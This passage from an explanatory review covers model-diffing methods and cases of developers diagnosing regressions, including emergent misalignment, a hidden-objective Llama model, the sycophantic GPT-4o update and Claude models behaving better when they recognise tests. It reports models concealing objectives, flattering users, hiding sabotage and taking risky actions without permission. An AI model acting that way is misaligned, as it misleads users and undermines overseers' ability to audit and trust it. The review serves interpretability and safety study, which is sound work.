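ADL clearly helped the agent find the subject. Even so, the agent identified most of the details in fewer than a third of cases.

Kassem and colleagues found that Delta-Crosscoder matched ADL on false facts, emergent misalignment and the guessing game, while ADL did better on subliminal learning. The comparison is rough because they used a different grader and took ADL's best published score for each task.

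The main objection to these results, raised by the ADL researchers themselves, is that narrow fine-tuning may leave an unusually strong signal. Every document in a narrow training set is about the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this explanation, they replaced the new version's component along $\bar\delta$ with the old version's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. This suggests the trace is a form of overfitting.

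Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent no longer reached an average score of 2 for any of the models, although some models had also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. ADL's 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would explain a typical update between model releases. The same is true of Delta-Crosscoder's results, because its tests used the same kinds of narrow training.

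### Diff Mining

If training makes a model favour certain words, its logits may reveal this without any hidden states. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both versions on ordinary text and calculate the change in every token's logit:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \mathrm{logit}^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \mathrm{logit}^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

One method compares a model's logits before and after training. At each position, it lists the $K$ tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The recommended settings are 1,000 passages, 30 positions in each, and a $K$ of 100. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token chosen at random would appear in 0.1% of the lists on average. The two versions of the model need the same tokenizer.

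The tests used models that had learned the false baking facts, with zero to two ordinary documents mixed in for each baking document. Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio, and the agent scored higher with it. This matters because ADL struggles with mixed data. But the comparison used only models built from Qwen3 1.7B and only the logit-lens form of ADL, which its developers had found weaker than Patchscope.

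A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Other researchers had trained it to believe false claims about reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this. In an earlier contest on a model of this kind, some teams failed to uncover the hidden objective after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the biases, including these:

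| Token | Share of lists | Preference the model attributes to reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Code in the Kotlin language without nullable types |
| chocolate | 12.5% | Recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong |
| decimal | 10.8% | Numbers with at least one decimal place |
| math | 8.9% | Reassurance that maths can be difficult |

An auditor can learn from the words which subject to investigate, but not what the bias is. Kocher and colleagues could match "math" to a bias because they had the full list of biases, but an auditor without that list would still need to test how the model answers maths questions. The choice of text also matters, since a bias about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

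A second version of the method groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group contained mostly baking words and another mostly programming words. This could help separate several changes in the same update.

Diff Mining also takes little compute. At the recommended settings it compares 30,000 positions, while Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoders on about 200 million tokens. Diff Mining is therefore a sensible first step when engineers have the logits from both versions of a model.

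### Comparing only the replies

Engineers who can see only a model's replies can ask another language model to describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this in four steps:

1. Collect both versions' replies to 1,000 real user prompts.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of replies.
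3. Group similar differences together.
4. Summarise each group as a claim, such as "the new version uses more tables".

The study compared this with an SAE-based method, which passes both sets of replies through a third model and looks for SAE features that are active more often on one set than on the other. Neither method reads the hidden states of the models being compared, so the study doesn't test crosscoders or ADL.

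A language-model judge used 500 new prompts to measure how often each claim applied (its frequency) and, when it did apply, how often it identified the right version (its accuracy). The two methods scored about the same on both. The language-model method described broader behaviour, while the SAE method often identified particular words or symbols.

Both methods found that a preview release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's. Both methods also found that a model trained on risky financial tips gave harmful advice. That claim had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Only the language-model method detected that the same model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

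### Questions that need hidden states

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. The assumption never appeared in the model's replies to the researchers' prompts, so neither method could detect it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they didn't test this. Better prompts might also have brought it out, although an engineer would first have to suspect the assumption.

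Finding where a change happens also requires hidden states, but the diffing methods don't automatically show the location. Minder and colleagues, Kassem and colleagues and the ADL paper all worked mainly at one middle layer. A feature found there may have started in any earlier layer. To locate the cause, engineers would have to repeat the analysis at several depths or use the feature's direction in activation patching.

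A feature can also suggest a repair, which a description of the replies can't do by itself. Kassem and colleagues made harmful answers less common by suppressing the main feature they found in the models with emergent misalignment. But amplifying the feature in the original model had a stronger effect than suppressing it in the fine-tuned one, so the feature probably accounted for only part of the change. They found a second feature that controlled refusals. Suppressing it made the models comply with harmful requests, so engineers should check that a repair doesn't cause a new regression.

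## How AI developers have used internal evidence to diagnose regressions

Most tests of diffing methods use small open models with faults that researchers planted deliberately. AI companies can look inside their own large models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of what they found. In most of these cases, users or output tests revealed the problem first. Internal evidence then helped explain some of the problems, and the companies diagnosed others without it.

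### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment when GPT-4o, which they had fine-tuned to write insecure code, began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the problem by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice didn't do this.

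A test with 44 prompts, graded by another model, detected the change but didn't show why such narrow training did such broad harm. To find out, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation rose most.

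The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment normally activated on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less so. The increase in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because this makes those answers more likely, and the model picks up the character's other habits too. The researchers also saw some evidence for this explanation without using an SAE: when they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

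The researchers also mixed good and bad data in different proportions to see whether the feature would give an earlier warning than the output test.

| Training data | Share of bad data at which the feature clearly rose | Share at which the output test found misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% | 75% |
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |

The feature responded to a smaller proportion of bad data, but because each proportion required a separate fine-tuned model, the experiment doesn't show that the feature would rise earlier during a single training run. It's also unclear whether the models trained on 5% bad data had anything wrong with them. The feature might have revealed a fault that the 44 prompts missed, or a change too small to matter.

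A model trained to cheat on programming tasks is a more convincing case. It scored 0% on the same misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other output tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. The feature's increased activity reflected a real problem that the main test missed, though the other output tests also detected it.

Wang and colleagues used prompts already known to bring out the bad behaviour to help choose the feature. An engineer looking for an unknown regression wouldn't have those prompts. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three features related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. Someone could read through a list that short, but the study didn't test whether steering could pick out the harmful features without the original prompts. The researchers describe their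 case as relatively easy, because the behaviour was known and obvious and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

### Repairing the misaligned models

The simplest repair was to fine-tune the model on correct data, which didn't require hidden states. Wang and colleagues did this for 35 steps of four examples each, on a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. An engineer who checked only the misalignment score could easily miss this difference. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

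A regression can also come from something the model has lost. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Using steering to restore it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherent replies also below 1%. The other features that reduced misalignment made the replies less coherent.

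In the reverse test, suppressing many of these helpful features in the original model did little to make it malicious, whereas amplifying the toxic persona made it malicious. A feature can therefore be enough to repair a regression even if losing it wouldn't have caused the regression by itself. Activation patching has the same asymmetry between restoring a behavior and breaking it.

### Attributing bad replies to features

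The features that change most between two versions may have little to do with the bad behaviour. Further work at OpenAI, by Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by their estimated effect on particular replies instead. The method needs only one model and pairs of replies to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the attribution is

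$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the hidden state, $\bar a$ is the average state over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector. The gradient $g_t$ shows how a small change in the state would change the loss on the reply. A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce that reply.

For example, suppose a feature's value is 5 on this prompt and 1 on average, and each increase of 1 lowers the loss on the bad reply by 0.2. The attribution is $-(-0.2) \times 4 = 0.8$, so returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.8 and make the bad reply less likely. A feature with a value of 50 would get an attribution of zero if changing it didn't affect the loss.

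The researchers average the attribution over the prompt's tokens and subtract the result for the acceptable reply. The subtraction removes much of what the two replies have in common. Because they use gradients, they don't have to run the model separately for each of about two million features. But the formula assumes that a feature's effect grows linearly, which can be badly wrong for large changes, so they test the top 100 features by steering.

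Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, and on another that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could change the behaviour than the top 100 by difference in activation did. They expect ranking by difference in activation to do even worse after broad training, which changes many things at once.

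The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. It was active on heated political argument, and amplifying it had the strongest steering effect on both behaviours. Someone reading only the replies might not suspect that malice and excessive validation share a cause. However, someone had to find and label the bad replies before the analysis could begin, so this method diagnoses known faults rather than discovering new ones.

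### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's account of the regression, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

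Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, people in a small trial liked the new version, and the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch and completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and early usage had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

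OpenAI didn't mention internal evidence in its account of the regression. It explained the problem by reviewing its training changes and the gaps in its tests, and it could restore the old version without knowing which features had changed. Afterwards it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

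Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ask in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* whether diffing could have caught the problem with GPT-4o, and answer "maybe". They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. Anthropic later made a similar suggestion about its crosscoder for models of different architecture. Neither group tested the idea on GPT-4o, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a test either.

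The Gemma experiments had mixed results. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE directly on the difference between the base and chat models' hidden states. In their earlier test of crosscoders, the crosscoder had closed about 60% of the gap to the chat model's predictions. This SAE closed 88%. But when they looked for changed features with an SAE trained on the base model, which is close to OpenAI's method, they couldn't interpret the results. They suggest several possible reasons, including that chat training had changed the model too much or that their SAE was too small.

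The second model that Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied validated users' beliefs, a fault similar to that of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI doesn't identify that model, though, and the researchers started from replies they already knew were bad. Their result makes it more plausible that sycophancy has a recognisable internal cause, but doesn't show that anyone would have noticed that cause before the launch.

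A warning from a diffing tool might not have prevented the launch. OpenAI's testers had already raised doubts, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user data. A rise in a feature that seemed related to praise would have been another sign to interpret. A direct test for sycophancy would have been easier to act on, because it could have measured how often the new version's replies were worse.

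### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's replies worse. Users noticed first, but their early complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

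Whether a layer check could have helped depends on where each fault was:

| Fault | Location | Could comparing hidden states reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to the wrong servers | Before the layers | Only if the comparison used the servers that handled the requests |
| The software gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens | Not stated | Only if the error began in the layers |
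| The software sometimes dropped the most likely token | After the logits | No |

A bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

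Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-prompt servers gave worse replies. If those servers calculated something differently, the hidden states recorded for the same prompt would differ between the two types of server. But the mistake was sending requests to the wrong server, and a layer check on the correct server would have passed. Logging which server handled each request would be a more direct test.

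**Unsuitable tokens.** A faulty setting on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic traced this to a performance optimisation, but doesn't say which calculation it disrupted. Comparing hidden states with those from a trusted program could have located an error in a layer, but not one in the step that turns logits into probabilities, since every hidden state would have been correct. Anthropic reversed the change and added an output check for unexpected characters.

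The third bug, which dropped tokens, was in the code that selects the next token. Claude normally considers only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.99 or 0.999. The probabilities are spread across several chips, so finding the highest ones takes time, and Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

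A workaround for an older problem had hidden the bug in approximate top-k. In 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and it added the workaround. It later traced the problem to parts of the software that used different numerical precision and so ranked different tokens as most likely. In August 2025, it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug.

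Given the same text, a working and a faulty version would have produced the same hidden states and logits. A useful comparison gives the exact and approximate methods the same logits and checks whether they select the same tokens. TTrace tests modules in the same way when it overwrites their inputs. Anthropic's engineers reproduced the bug in a small program, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company then switched to the exact method.

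The top-k bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Layer checks could make this kind of fault disappear, because recording hidden states adds operations to the program.

The postmortem doesn't describe using hidden states to diagnose the three faults. Anthropic plans more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing of the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints.

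### Comparing new Claude models with their predecessors

Anthropic has used internal evidence before releases to check whether a better test score reflects better behaviour. For its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did in about 11% of cases. But the new model described the scenario as a test more than 80% of the time, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real situations.

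Another concern was that four SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities", had become more active on such tests during training. Anthropic reran the scenarios while suppressing, one at a time, these features and ten other directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Suppressing any of them made the replies mention a test less often, and suppressing some also led to unethical actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features led to no unethical actions, so the disturbance alone probably wasn't the cause.

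In the first set of scenarios, the most effective suppression brought the model's rate of unethical actions close to Sonnet 4's, but not above it. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression caused bad behaviour in only one or a few cases, while Sonnet 4 behaved badly in more than 40%. On a test about financial crimes, suppression caused no bad behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly, but not solely, on recognising tests. It couldn't rule out that some of the directions also represented ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would have worsened the model's behaviour for a reason other than test recognition.

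An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same treatment, and in some cases it behaved worse than Sonnet 4. Later training had therefore improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. Developers couldn't have separated this improvement from the effect of recognising tests using the original scores alone, although more realistic scenarios might have allowed them to.

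Anthropic also compared the models without using hidden states, by exaggerating the difference between their logits:

$$z = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

If a token's logit rises from 2 in the old model to 3 in the new one, setting $\alpha$ to 1 raises it to 4. Replies generated from these exaggerated logits mentioned tests more openly and were blunter, sometimes giving users with mistaken beliefs a "reality check". Anthropic thinks the bluntness probably comes from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and that taking those efforts too far might make a model rude. OpenAI could have compared two versions of GPT-4o in the same way, since the method requires only their logits.

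Anthropic also compared the internals of models when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, and its *System Card* (2026) for that model has a section on white-box model diffing. Testing found that some behaviours had become worse than in earlier models. Opus 4.6 was better at hiding sabotage, and it sometimes took risky actions on a computer without asking permission. The card discusses the risky actions under behavioural evidence, which suggests that output tests revealed them. Anthropic decided that none of these changes was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment.

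Engineers used SAE features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, describes an automated system that flagged transcripts with unusually high feature activations. In one, a feature related to guilt was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. This method can help people find transcripts worth reading, but it doesn't compare the model with its predecessor.

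The website allthings.how described a later comparison that found a possible regression, apparently in Claude Opus 4.7. Suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test increased deception more than in earlier models. Fewer than 1% of transcripts in the standard behavioural audit mentioned being tested, so counting such mentions would have given little warning. Anthropic said the finding needed further work, but released the model without fully resolving it.
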